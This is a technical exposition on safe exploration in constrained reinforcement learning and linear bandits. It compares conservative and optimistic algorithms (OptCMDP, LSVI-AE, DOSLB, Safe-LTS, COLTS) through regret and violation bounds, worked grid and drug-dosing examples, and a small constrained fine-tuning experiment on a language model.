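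They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for 300 rounds with three seeds. The judgments came from simulated evaluators based on existing scoring models.

| Method | Policies below the threshold | Worst margin | Final helpfulness (start: 2.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | none | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Multiplier method | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

The cautious method improved helpfulness about two thirds as much as the multiplier method did. Some of the difference comes from policies that the threshold rules out, since the multiplier method's acceptable policies averaged 2.86.

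The experiment adjusted only eight of the model's roughly three billion parameters. This limited the number of judgments needed to estimate a direction, which rises steeply with the number of parameters. The thresholds apply to averages over many prompts, so a policy with a positive margin can still give a harmful answer to an individual prompt.

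## Bold exploration with optimistic cost estimates

A bold learner does not need the safe starting point that the conservative algorithms all require, but it violates constraints as it gathers information.

### The price of ruling out one action

Suppose that an action's cost lies between 0 and 1 and that its mean exceeds the per-step limit by $g$. If the recorded average equals the true mean, the learner rules the action out once the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, falls below $g$. That takes about

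$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2g^2}\quad\text{trials, with a total violation of}\quad ng=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2g}.$$

At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), an action with an excess of 0.5 takes 11 trials to rule out and adds a little over 5 to the total. An action with an excess of 0.05 takes 1,060 trials and adds 53.

Still milder actions do not keep pushing up the total, because at some point the run ends before the learner has ruled them out.

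| Excess per trial | Trials needed | Total after 1,000 trials | Total after 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 1,060 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.005 | 106,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.0005 | 10.6 million | 0.5 | 50 |

The worst excess for a run of $K$ trials is the one that the learner detects just as the run ends. Setting $gK$ equal to $\ln(2/\delta)/(2g)$ gives

$$g=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}\quad\text{and a total of}\quad \sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2/\delta)}{2}},$$

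which is 51 for 1,000 trials and 515 for 100,000. The worst case therefore grows with the square root of the number of trials.

The same growth rate follows without any assumption about $g$ or the recorded average. As long as the learner still allows an action and the action's confidence interval contains its true mean, that mean can exceed the limit by at most the full width of the interval. The width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt K$ is less than $2\sqrt K$, so the total violation is at most $2\sqrt{2K\ln(2/\delta)}$, or 206 for 1,000 trials. This is four times the earlier figure because the recorded average may be below the true mean. Most proofs about bold exploration add up interval widths this way.

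Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, proved versions of both results for a learner that chooses among many actions and is optimistic about reward as well as cost. The learner stops choosing an unsafe action sooner if that action also earns less than the best safe one, since either its cost or its low reward can rule it out.

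### OptCMDP

In a CMDP, the agent must evaluate whole policies and learn both where its actions lead and what costs they incur. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) credits Efroni and colleagues with the first regret analysis of the main types of algorithm for this problem. Their algorithm OptCMDP, the bold baseline in the DOPE experiments, plans each episode in four steps.

1. It computes the average reward and cost of every action it has tried, and how often each next state followed.
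2. It replaces each average cost with its lowest plausible value and each average reward with its highest.
3. It collects all the sets of next-state probabilities that still fit the data.
4. From these it picks a policy and a set of probabilities together, so as to maximise reward while keeping the optimistic cost within the limit. It then runs the policy.

Step 4 always has a solution if the confidence intervals contain the true values. The true probabilities are then among the candidates, and the lowest plausible costs are no higher than the true costs, so the best safe policy satisfies the estimated cost constraint. OptPess-LP is not guaranteed a solution in its early episodes, so it needs a baseline policy to fall back on.

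OptCMDP can always choose the best safe policy, so the reward it predicts for its chosen policy is at least the true optimum. The predicted cost of that policy is within the limit. Any actual shortfall in reward or excess in cost must therefore come from estimation errors, which shrink for the states and actions the agent visits.

Efroni and colleagues measure OptCMDP by hard violation and a stricter form of regret, neither of which allows cancellation between episodes. Strict regret counts only the episodes in which the agent earns less than the best safe policy, so extra reward from an unsafe episode cannot make up for a poor one. For example, the grid robot that alternates between the flooded route and the detour has zero ordinary regret after 100 episodes, but its strict regret is 50 because it earned one point less than the best safe policy in each of its 50 detours.

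Leaving out constants and logarithms, both totals for OptCMDP are at most

$$\sqrt{SNH^4K}+\big(\sqrt N+H\big)H^2SA,$$

where $N$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in the one-action calculation. The second term is fixed but large. In the grid, where every move has one possible result, it comes to 110,000. An episode there can exceed the limit of 0.5 by at most 9.5, so the bound would permit the worst possible violation in each of the first 11,000 episodes. It gives the long-run growth rate and very little information about the start.

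OptCMDP is also slow to compute. Its linear program has a variable for every combination of step, state, action and next state, or 25,000 in the grid. A variant called OptCMDP-bonus plans in a single estimated model and subtracts a larger amount from each cost to allow for errors in the next-state probabilities. This reduces the variables to 1,000 but raises the fixed term in the bound from 110,000 to 875 million.

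Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier need even less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only the soft totals for them. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difficulty to oscillation like that of the alternating robot. In 2024, according to *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), researchers obtained the first hard-violation guarantees for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together. That paper then achieved the optimal growth rate by changing the multiplier update.

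Optimistic cost estimates during training can still lead to a strictly safe final policy. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang subtracts a margin from every estimated cost, as OptCMDP-bonus does. It plans with a slightly looser limit when the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, and with a tighter limit when no violation is allowed. The tightening compensates for the underestimated costs.

### Limits at every step

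OptCMDP limits the average cost of an episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) applies optimism to a limit on the cost of every state the agent enters. Its algorithm, SUCBVI, starts by assuming that all states are safe and that no action leads to a dangerous one. It marks a state as unsafe once the state's lowest plausible cost exceeds the limit. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it then marks every state where each available action has already led to a marked state. In unmarked states, the agent takes only actions that have never led to a marked state. In marked states, it ignores safety and pursues reward, because no action is known to guarantee a way out.

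The agent can break the limit in two ways. It can misjudge the cost of a state, which adds a total violation of order $\sqrt{SHK}$, by the same sum of interval widths as before. It can also take an action that leads to a state it has never led to before, and the agent's plan may then be worthless for the rest of the episode. This can happen only once for each combination of step, state, action and next state, so it happens at most $S^2AH$ times, with a violation of at most $H$ each time. In the grid, where each move leads to one place, it can happen at most 1,000 times, for a total violation of at most 10,000.

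If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed gap, the misjudged costs add only about $S/\text{gap}$ times a logarithmic factor. The square root appears when unsafe states can exceed the limit by arbitrarily small amounts.

### How LSVI-AE chooses an action

Wei and colleagues designed LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration) for problems with too many states to list, where $m$ known features describe each state and action. Costs run from −1 to 1 and the limit is zero, so any positive mean cost is a violation. The agent isn't given a safe policy, a safe action or a map of safe states. It has to find safe actions itself, and the only safety assumption is that every state has at least one. This excludes dead ends such as the dry square at the bottom of the ramp, so LSVI-AE doesn't need SUCBVI's backward search for states that lead to them.

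The algorithm uses four quantities.

1. The reward estimate $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its current policy to the end of the episode. The agent fits it to past data by least squares and adds a bonus, which is largest for combinations of features it has rarely seen.
2. The cost estimate $\underline c(s,a)$ is the lowest plausible cost of the action. The agent fits a formula to past costs and subtracts a margin.
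3. The penalty is the weight $Z$ times the estimated excess, $[\underline c(s,a)]_+$. The agent takes the action with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a)-Z\,[\underline c(s,a)]_+ .$$
4. The weight $Z$ starts at 1, with a separate weight for each step of the episode. After each episode the agent adds any observed excess to it. If the result is lower than the number of episodes completed, the agent raises it to that number.

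An ordinary Lagrange multiplier also rewards actions for being well below the limit, and it falls after safe behaviour. LSVI-AE instead applies no penalty to any action whose lowest plausible cost is below zero, no matter how far below. Safe episodes also never reduce $Z$, so the agent cannot use them to offset a later violation.

Suppose an action is expected to earn 2 points more reward than the best safe alternative and has an estimated excess of 0.02. With a weight of 10, the penalty is 0.2, so the agent takes the action. After 200 episodes, the weight is at least 200 and the penalty at least 4, so the agent declines it. The agent therefore tolerates a small estimated excess at first and almost none later, however much reward is at stake. It keeps trying actions that might be safe because their costs are so uncertain, since their estimated excess is zero.

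### Why the violations stay limited

The proof splits the true excess of each chosen action into the excess the agent had already estimated and the error in that estimate.

The growing penalty weight limits the estimated excess, which is the amount by which an action's lowest plausible cost exceeds zero. Every state has a safe action. If the confidence intervals hold, that action's lowest plausible cost is at most zero, so it carries no penalty and scores at least zero. The agent picks the action with the highest score, so the chosen action also scores at least zero. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its $Q$ value, which is at most $H$. The weight in episode $k$ is at least $k$, so the estimated excess is at most $H/k$. In a 15-step task, that is 0.15 after 100 episodes and 0.015 after 1,000. Adding up $H/k$ over all steps and episodes gives about $H^2\ln K$.

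The error in the estimate is at most the full width of the confidence interval. The complete bound of Wei and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Hard}(K)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{width}_{k,h}\;+\;2H^2\ln K .$$

The sum of widths grows with $\sqrt K$, as it did for a single action, and soon exceeds the logarithm. The penalty ensures that the agent acts on its evidence, but no penalty can make the agent gather that evidence faster.

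The regret bound also requires optimism about cost. The best safe policy's actions have true costs of at most zero, so their lowest plausible costs are also at most zero, and the agent never penalises them. Its reward estimates therefore stay at or above the true optimum. If the agent used the highest plausible costs instead, it might heavily penalise the best safe action and never try it.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{m^3H^4K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wei and colleagues list the same order for an earlier algorithm that is given a safe action for every state. By these bounds, starting with known safe actions removes the violations but does not speed up reward learning.

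For costs that are linear in the features, the paper states a hard violation bound of order $H\sqrt{mK}$. The intermediate steps in the appendix give $Hm\sqrt K$ instead, because the margin on each cost estimate itself contains a factor of $\sqrt m$. Both bounds depend on the number of episodes in the same way. For costs that are smooth but not linear, the bound becomes $H\gamma_K\sqrt K$, where $\gamma_K$ measures how much $K$ observations can reveal about the cost function. This bound is useful only if $\gamma_K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$, since otherwise the permitted violation per episode does not shrink.

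*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) extends the square-root rate to limits on the cost of a whole episode. It allows rewards and costs to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next and does not assume that any policy has slack. Both regret and hard violation grow as $\sqrt K$. The best earlier result for changing rewards in this setting was $K^{3/4}$, and it bounded only soft violation. After 10,000 episodes, $K^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt K$ is 100. The agent's task is easier in one respect, because at the end of each episode it learns the reward and cost of every action, including those it did not take. It therefore needs to explore only to find out where actions lead.

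### Can any learner do better?

Two environments might differ only in the mean cost of one high-reward action, which is exactly at the limit in one and 0.01 over it in the other. A learner needs on the order of 10,000 trials of the action to tell them apart. If it uses the action in most of its first 10,000 rounds, it does well in the safe environment, but its total violation in the unsafe one approaches 100, the square root of 10,000. If it avoids the action, it has no violations but gives up the reward even in the safe environment. The same dilemma arises for a run of any length if the difference in cost shrinks as the run gets longer.

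Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most $HK/24$ in every problem, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{SHK}$ in some problem. The condition on regret matters because a learner that ignores reward can sometimes avoid violations by doing nothing.

Wei and colleagues state a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HK}$ on hard violation for any algorithm, which would make LSVI-AE's dependence on $K$ optimal. The example in their appendix doesn't establish this for a learner that observes costs. In the states where the choice matters, the safe action has a cost of 0 and every other action has a cost of 1. With four features there are only eight actions, so the learner could try them until it found the safe one, making at most seven mistakes per step. Xiong and colleagues' result therefore better supports a square-root dependence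 on $K$, although it concerns unsafe states rather than unsafe actions.

OptPess-LP and DOPE have no violations, and their regret also grows only as $\sqrt K$. This does not contradict the lower bound, which applies to learners that must handle every problem without being told a safe policy. OptPess-LP and DOPE start with more knowledge. Liu and colleagues give OptPess-LP a baseline policy with some slack, and in the two-worlds example the agent could use that slack to collect its 10,000 observations without ever exceeding the limit.

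When the limit applies at every step, the agent cannot use slack this way and needs other knowledge. One algorithm that Wei and colleagues discuss requires a known safe action in every state and assumes linear costs and continuous actions. It works outwards from the safe action, much as the region-growing methods do from a safe state. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) also handles unsafe states and satisfies the limit at every step, but its agent starts with a known network of safe states and actions.

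This knowledge need not be exact. DOPE requires the exact cost of a known policy, but *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) assumes only a known policy and an upper bound on its cost that is below the limit.

Even with a safe starting point, a learner sometimes has to risk violations to achieve low regret. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) shows that if a learner cannot expand its known safe set, like the robot at the edge of the trench, it can guarantee safety in every round only by losing at least a fixed amount of reward per round forever.

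### The Frozen Lake experiment

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on Frozen Lake, a simulated 10-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. Each move had a 90% chance of going in the intended direction and a 5% chance of slipping to each side. Each run had 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. The reward was 6 for reaching the goal and 0.01 for any other step. The cost was 1 for hitting a hazard and −1 for a safe action. Each of the 400 combinations of square and move had its own feature, so the agent could not apply what it learned on one square to another.

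An experiment compared LSVI-AE with LSVI, which ignores costs entirely, and LSVI-Primal, a primal-dual learner that updates its policy and a Lagrange multiplier together. LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as LSVI at a much lower cost. LSVI-Primal made little progress and did better than LSVI only on cost. A map of the squares visited after 500 episodes showed that LSVI-AE had largely stopped taking unsafe actions and had found the best route.

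The costs in this task particularly disadvantage LSVI-Primal because it adds the signed cost to its multiplier, so one safe action cancels one collision. The multiplier at a given step can stay near zero as long as the agent hits a hazard at that step in fewer than half of its episodes. The result is good evidence that penalizing only the excess works better than an ordinary multiplier when safe steps must not offset unsafe ones.

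The LSVI-AE experiment did not compare bold with conservative exploration, because neither of the other algorithms was conservative. A direct test would need a second agent that knows a safe action in every state and uses the highest plausible cost where LSVI-AE uses the lowest. Xiong and colleagues did include a conservative algorithm, OptPess, in their experiment, along with OptCMDP-bonus. SUCBVI approached the best reward available under the per-step limit, while the other constrained learners settled on policies with a low average cost. Those learners were designed to limit the average cost of an episode, however, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of caution from the effect of a different limit.

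The theorem also does not explain LSVI-AE's low cost in the experiment. Over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps each, the total violation cannot exceed 15,000, but with the constants in the appendix and 95% confidence for the cost estimates, the sum of widths is more than two million. The agent did far better than its guarantee, as learning algorithms often do in small tasks.

### Does early aggression make later episodes safer?

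The theorem supports part of the claim by Wei and colleagues that exploring aggressively early on makes most later periods safer. If the total violation grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, the average per episode shrinks towards zero, so a bold learner with no prior knowledge eventually becomes safe. If the total followed the square root exactly, half of the violation would occur in the first quarter of the run.

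The theorem gives an upper bound for one algorithm, and the bound would also hold if most violations came late. It therefore does not show that the early violations cause the later safety, or that a more careful start would have led to a higher total. LSVI-AE uses the lowest plausible cost throughout, with no separate aggressive phase, and it becomes stricter because the intervals narrow and the weight grows. Wei and colleagues do not compare it with a learner that takes the same risks on a different schedule.

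Ruling out the action with an excess of 0.05 takes 1,060 trials and adds 53 to the total, whether the learner makes those trials in the first week or spreads them over a year. For a single action, making the trials early lets the learner start avoiding it sooner but does not lower the total.

Bold exploration can lower the total violation when one action gives information about others. Suppose a robot knows that average damage is proportional to water depth, and the limit is 0.05 per step. Water 1 cm deep causes average damage of 0.1, which is 0.05 over the limit. Learning this by driving through 1 cm of water takes the usual 1,060 visits, for a total violation of 53. Water 9 cm deep causes average damage of 0.9. The robot can divide its measurement there by nine to estimate the damage at 1 cm, which also divides the measurement error by nine. Fourteen visits to the deep water are therefore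 enough, for a total violation of about 12.

A conservative robot could learn the same thing without any violation if somebody told it that water 0.4 cm deep is safe. The damage there is only 0.04 on average, so the robot would need about 6,600 visits to estimate the slope precisely enough. In this example the bold robot learns hundreds of times faster. It has fewer violations than a robot that keeps testing the borderline case, but more than one that can learn at a safe depth. LSVI-AE chooses the actions with the highest estimated reward, so any useful information it gains about danger is a by-product.

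## A direct comparison in safe linear bandits

The experiment with LSVI-AE included no conservative algorithm for comparison, and other experiments used comparison algorithms designed for a different kind of limit. The safe linear bandit, a decision problem without states, allows a fairer comparison because conservative and bold learners can tackle the same problem under the same limit. In each round, the learner picks an action and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. Its action doesn't affect the next round, so there are no routes to plan or dead ends to avoid.

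*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) uses drug trials as its main example. In each round, a doctor treats a new patient by choosing an action $x$, which is a list of doses, one for each of $m$ drugs. The expected benefit is a weighted sum of the doses, and so is each side effect, such as a drop in a heart-function or liver-function score. Medical experts have set a limit τ for each side effect. The doctor knows these limits but has to estimate the weights from patients who respond differently to the same treatment.

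The limits apply to every patient, because giving one patient a placebo does not make up for overdosing another. The two totals of interest are therefore strict regret and hard violation:

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\theta\cdot(x^*-x_t)\big]_+,\qquad \text{Hard}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_i\,(a_i\cdot x_t-\tau_i)\Big]_+ .$$

Here θ holds the weights for benefit, $a_i$ holds those for side effect $i$, and $x^*$ is the best mixture that respects every limit.

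### Approaching the limit from above or below

With a single drug, the two strategies differ only in the dose they choose. Say each unit of the drug brings one point of benefit and 0.5 units of side effect, and the limit on side effects is 0.25. The best safe dose is then 0.5. If the data put the side effect per unit between 0.4 and 0.6, a conservative doctor plans for 0.6 and gives a dose of 0.42, which gives up about 0.08 points of benefit. A bold doctor plans for 0.4 and gives 0.625, which exceeds the limit by about 0.06. Once the data narrow the range to between 0.49 and 0.51, the conservative dose rises to 0.49 and the bold dose falls to 0.51, so both are close to the best safe dose.

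Higher doses are also more informative, just as deeper water was for the robot that knew damage was proportional to depth, so a conservative learner that has to start with tiny doses learns slowly at first.

### How DOSLB chooses a mixture

Chen and colleagues' bold algorithm, DOSLB (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Linear Bandit), is optimistic about both benefit and side effects. It takes four steps in each round.

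1. It estimates the weights for benefit and for each side effect by fitting a linear formula to all past responses.
2. It forms a set of plausible weights around each estimate. These sets are narrow for mixtures similar to those it has tried often and wide for unfamiliar ones.
3. It permits every mixture that meets all the limits under at least one plausible set of weights.
4. Among the permitted mixtures, it gives the one with the highest plausible benefit and records the response.

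As with OptCMDP, any excess or lost benefit comes from estimation errors, and adding these up over all rounds shows that regret and violation both grow no faster than about $m\sqrt T$. A later version of the work, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024), renames the algorithm DOSS. It starts from this bound and examines whether a learner can do better.

### Why one of the two totals must grow

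In a linear problem, the best mixture lies at a corner, where several limits meet. If all the limits are known, the learner can list the corners and only has to find the best one. Regret then grows only as $\ln^2 T$. When $T$ rises from 1,000 patients to a million, $\ln^2 T$ grows by a factor of 4 and $\sqrt T$ by a factor of about 32.

Chen and colleagues prove that this fails when the limits are unknown. For every algorithm there is a problem in which expected regret or expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt T$. These problems are easy by the usual standard, since every wrong corner either falls short of the best benefit or breaks a limit by at least 1/8.

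Their proof uses the same dilemma as the two environments that differ only in the cost of one action, but with a single drug whose dose can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the side effect per unit of dose is either 0.495 or 0.505, and the limit is 0.25 as before. A dose of 0 is clearly too low and a dose of 1 too high. The best dose is about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. If the variation between patients has a standard deviation of 1, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 10,000 patients, even at full dose.

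Until then, the doctor has to choose between two risks. If the drug is the milder one, doses of 0.5 or less lose at least 0.005 points per patient, which adds up to 50 points over 10,000 patients. If the drug is the harsher one, doses of 0.5 or more exceed the limit by at least 0.0025 per patient, for a total violation of 25. As before, shrinking the difference between the two cases extends the argument to longer runs.

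The learner quickly finds out which limit matters but cannot locate it exactly. This difficulty disappears if there are only finitely many doses. If the drug came only in tablets of 0.2 units, for example, and the side effect per unit was 0.5, the doctor would only need to learn that two tablets are safe and three are not. Gangrade and colleagues prove that with finitely many options, regret and violation both grow only as $\ln^2 T$. Das, Azize and Basu, in *Safely Optimal*, find a similar obstacle when the aim is only to identify the best safe policy, and show that doing so exactly is statistically unstable.

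The lower bound requires only that either total regret or total violation be large, and the learner's strategy determines which. Conservative algorithms that start from a known safe point have no violations, but their regret grows as $\sqrt T$. DOSLB's violation grows as $\sqrt T$ and its regret only as $\ln^2 T$, under a mild condition that rules out, for instance, two unknown limits that coincide at the best mixture. Its regret is so low because, once it has found the right corner, it gives slightly too much, and the patient benefits at least as much as from the best safe mixture. It loses benefit only in the few rounds when it aims for the wrong corner.

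### Allowing a small tolerance

The total violation also becomes small if excesses below some tolerance ε do not count. In the single-drug example, suppose the bold doctor's excess after $t$ patients is $1/\sqrt t$. The total over 10,000 patients is about 200. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the first 400 patients count, and the part of their excess above the tolerance adds up to about 20. Later patients add nothing to this total. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the total.

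For the general problem, Chen and colleagues prove that DOSLB's violation beyond the tolerance is at most of order

$$\frac{m^2\ln^2 T}{\min(\Xi,\varepsilon)},$$

where Ξ measures how clearly the wrong corners are inferior. Regret has the same bound with Ξ alone in the denominator. Both totals therefore grow only polylogarithmically, meaning as a power of $\ln T$. The algorithm does not need to be told the tolerance, and the bound holds for every value of ε at once.

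They give two reasons for accepting a tolerance. The body's response is usually continuous, so a side effect slightly over the limit does practically the same harm as one slightly under it. Engineered systems likewise include wide safety factors. The limit also applies to an average, so some patients will have bad reactions even at a dose within it. But a tolerance of 0.05 ignores an excess of 0.04 even if it affects every patient forever, which is reasonable only if the limit was set with a safety margin.

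Chen and colleagues conclude that where small violations are acceptable, good performance requires bold methods. Existing conservative algorithms still have $\sqrt T$ regret in this case because they use the original limit. In the single-drug example, however, a conservative doctor who knew the tolerance in advance could aim for a limit of 0.30 instead of 0.25. This doctor would never exceed the tolerance, and would stop losing benefit once the uncertainty about the side effect fell below 0.05. A tolerance can therefore help a conservative learner too, provided the tolerance is known in advance and the learner has a safe place to start, neither of which DOSLB requires.

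### Safe-LTS, the conservative rival

Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS, an algorithm designed for the same problem in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019). In Thompson sampling, the learner explores by drawing a random set of weights near its current estimate, with more variation where it has less data, and acting as if those weights were correct.

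Safe-LTS draws random weights for the reward only. It treats the limit conservatively, allowing only actions that stay within it under every plausible set of weights. Among those actions, it takes the one with the highest reward under the random draw. It requires knowing at the start that doing nothing is safe and leaves some slack below the limit.

At first the permitted set is small, and the best action probably lies outside it. To keep the learner exploring, the random draws must make some permitted action look as good as the true best one reasonably often. The proof therefore requires the draws to vary more than in ordinary Thompson sampling. If all actions and weights have size at most 1 and the limit is 0.5, the draws must vary five times as much. The regret is then of order $m^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as for Thompson sampling without a limit.

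### The simulation

The test problem has two drugs. A unit of the first brings 1 point of benefit and a unit of the second brings 2. The dose of the first can be at most 1, and the dose of the second cannot exceed the dose of the first. The learner knows these two rules, but not that the side effect, which must stay at or below 0.5, equals the dose of the second drug. The best safe mixture is one unit of the first drug and half a unit of the second, for a benefit of 2. A full unit of each would bring 3 points but cause twice the permitted side effect.

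Chen and colleagues ran both algorithms for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 30 runs. The noise in each observation had a variance of 0.1. They gave Safe-LTS the information that using neither drug is safe, with a slack of 0.5, but gave DOSLB no information about which mixtures are safe.

| | DOSLB | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | about 0 | over 7,000 |
| Hard violation | about 800 | 0 |
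| Average side effect (limit 0.5) | about 0.58 | about 0.2 |

The last row follows from the totals. DOSLB exceeded the limit by 0.08 per round on average. Safe-LTS left about 3,000 units of permitted side effect unused, or 0.3 per round. (The main text of the 2024 version gives 3,000 as the "efficacy violation" of Safe-LTS, but this figure matches the unused room and not the lost benefit.)

Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the 20,000 points that the best safe mixture would have earned. Most of the loss came from using an average dose of 0.2 of the second drug instead of 0.5, a shortfall of 0.6 points per round, or 6,000 in total. The rest must have come from giving too little of the first drug. After 10,000 rounds, Safe-LTS was still well below the limit, probably in part because it started with no drugs. Giving no drugs has no side effect whatever the weights are, so it provides no information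 about them.

DOSLB lost almost no benefit, although its regret reached about 100 in a few runs. In most runs it aimed for a wrong corner fewer than 100 times. Its total violation kept growing, but more slowly over time, and with a tolerance of 0.05 violations had nearly stopped by round 5,000. If the total grew exactly with the square root of time, the excess in the last rounds would have been about 0.04, or 8% of the limit.

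In this test, bold exploration led to faster learning and more benefit, but it also caused violations. The bold learner did not have fewer violations than a conservative learner with a safe start, and a longer test would not change that.

Chen and colleagues describe DOSLB's violations as much milder than the inefficiency of Safe-LTS. But regret is measured in points of benefit and violation in units of side effect, so comparing the two numbers directly is not very informative. On these totals, DOSLB is preferable if avoiding a unit of excess side effect is worth less than about nine points of benefit. Otherwise, Safe-LTS is preferable.

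The evidence comes from one small problem with two drugs and one unknown limit. The algorithms also differ in how they explore rewards, not just in how cautious they are. Safe-LTS uses random draws and DOSLB uses the highest plausible reward, so some of the 7,000 may be due to the random draws. Some of DOSLB's violations come from a computational shortcut. Computing its exact action is intractable in general, so the simulation replaced the sets of plausible weights with larger boxes, which permit higher doses.

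Their prior knowledge was also unequal, and this is hard to correct. Safe-LTS could not run without a safe starting point, and Gangrade and colleagues point out that the literature on conservative methods does not account for what finding one requires. Even the obvious choice of giving no treatment can fail. If every dose of one drug needs a proportional dose of another to control its side effects, giving neither lies exactly on the limit and has no slack. It is also uncertain how relevant this is to real trials. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) quotes a 2015 review according to which nobody had yet used a bandit algorithm in an actual clinical trial.

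### Directional optimism

A learner can be bold about what to try while staying conservative about how much. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, observe that if every fraction of an allowed mixture is also allowed, the best mixture always goes as far as the limits permit in some direction, which here means a ratio between the drugs. The learner therefore has to find the best ratio and then the largest safe dose at that ratio.

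Their algorithm, ROFUL, first finds the mixture that DOSLB would choose. It then reduces all the doses by the same factor until even the highest plausible side effect is within the limit. Suppose the bold choice is 1 unit of the first drug and 0.8 of the second, and its highest plausible side effect is 1.0, twice the limit. ROFUL halves the doses to 0.5 and 0.4. The patient is safe, and the learner still gathers data about the ratio that looked most promising.

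With high probability, ROFUL never breaks the limit. Its regret is of order $m\sqrt T/\tau$, where τ is the limit, and grows at the same rate as that of other conservative methods. But if the best ratio is clearly better than all others, ROFUL chooses a wrong one only a polylogarithmic number of times. After that, finding the right dose is a problem with a single unknown, however many drugs there are.

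Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a standard conservative algorithm that chooses the mixture with the highest plausible reward among those it has already certified as safe. They ran 30 trials with ten random directions each. When the limit was between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower regret on average. When it was between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's varied more. Optimism about direction therefore sometimes reduced the regret caused by caution without adding violations. ROFUL still needs a starting point known to be safe with some slack, which here is giving no drugs.

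### What prior knowledge buys

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, developed COLTS, a method with three related algorithms that start with different amounts of knowledge. COLTS draws random weights for side effects as well as for rewards, then uses linear programming to find the best mixture for those weights. This makes it practical for problems much too large for DOSLB. With the shortcut from the simulation, DOSLB has to solve 16 optimisation problems per round for two drugs and one unknown limit, but about 3.6 trillion for nine drugs and nine unknown limits.

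The random draws have to be favourable often enough for the learner to explore. If COLTS drew the weights for each limit separately, the draws would rarely all be favourable at once. With nine limits and a one-in-four chance for each, for example, this would happen about once in 260,000 rounds. COLTS therefore uses a single random vector, which it adds to the reward weights and subtracts from the weights of every side effect. A mixture that looks more beneficial than expected then also looks safer than expected, and the chance of a favourable draw doesn't shrink as the number of limits grows.

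The three variants are as follows.

- S-COLTS knows a safe action with some slack. It first repeats that action until it has a rough estimate of the slack. Afterwards it takes the mixture that the random draw suggests and moves it towards the safe action until even the highest plausible side effects are within their limits. Gangrade and Saligrama relate this step to the scaling that Hutchinson and colleagues use.
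- E-COLTS knows no safe action but assumes that one with some slack exists. It uses the suggested mixture without moving it, and in some rounds it tries a fixed set of varied actions to make sure it learns about every direction.
- R-COLTS assumes only that some action respects the limits, even if none has any slack. It makes several random draws per round and uses the one that promises the highest reward.

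The table shows how each total grows, omitting constants and logarithms. Δ is the slack of a safe action, and $G$ is the benefit lost by taking that action instead of the best one.

| Variant | What it assumes | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | a known action with slack | $(1+G/\Delta)\sqrt{m^3T}$, plus a start-up cost of order $1/\Delta^2$ | 0 |
| E-COLTS | an unknown action with slack | $(1+G/\Delta)\sqrt{m^3T}$, plus a start-up cost of order $1/\Delta^4$ | $\sqrt{m^3T}$ |
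| R-COLTS | an action within the limits | $\sqrt{m^3T}$ | $\sqrt{m^3T}$ |

As in the comparison of bounds for LSVI-AE, knowing a safe action removes the violations but does not improve the regret bound. The bound for S-COLTS has an extra factor of $1+G/\Delta$, which Gangrade and Saligrama interpret as the extra regret from always being safe. This factor is smaller when the safe action loses less reward, even if its slack is the same. In the two-drug problem, giving neither drug loses 2 points and has a slack of 0.5, so the factor is 5. Giving a full dose of the first drug and none of the second loses only 1 point with the same slack, so the factor is 3.

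The same factor appears for E-COLTS, but it is calculated for whichever action with slack gives the lowest bound, and the learner doesn't have to know which one that is. The start-up term in the bound can be much larger, because the learner explores in all directions instead of starting from a known safe action. Halving the slack multiplies this term by 16.

E-COLTS assumes some slack, which mainly saves computing time compared with R-COLTS. It solves at most one linear program per round, while R-COLTS needs to solve about 90 in round 10,000 to guarantee its bounds with 95% confidence, although this number grows only logarithmically with time.

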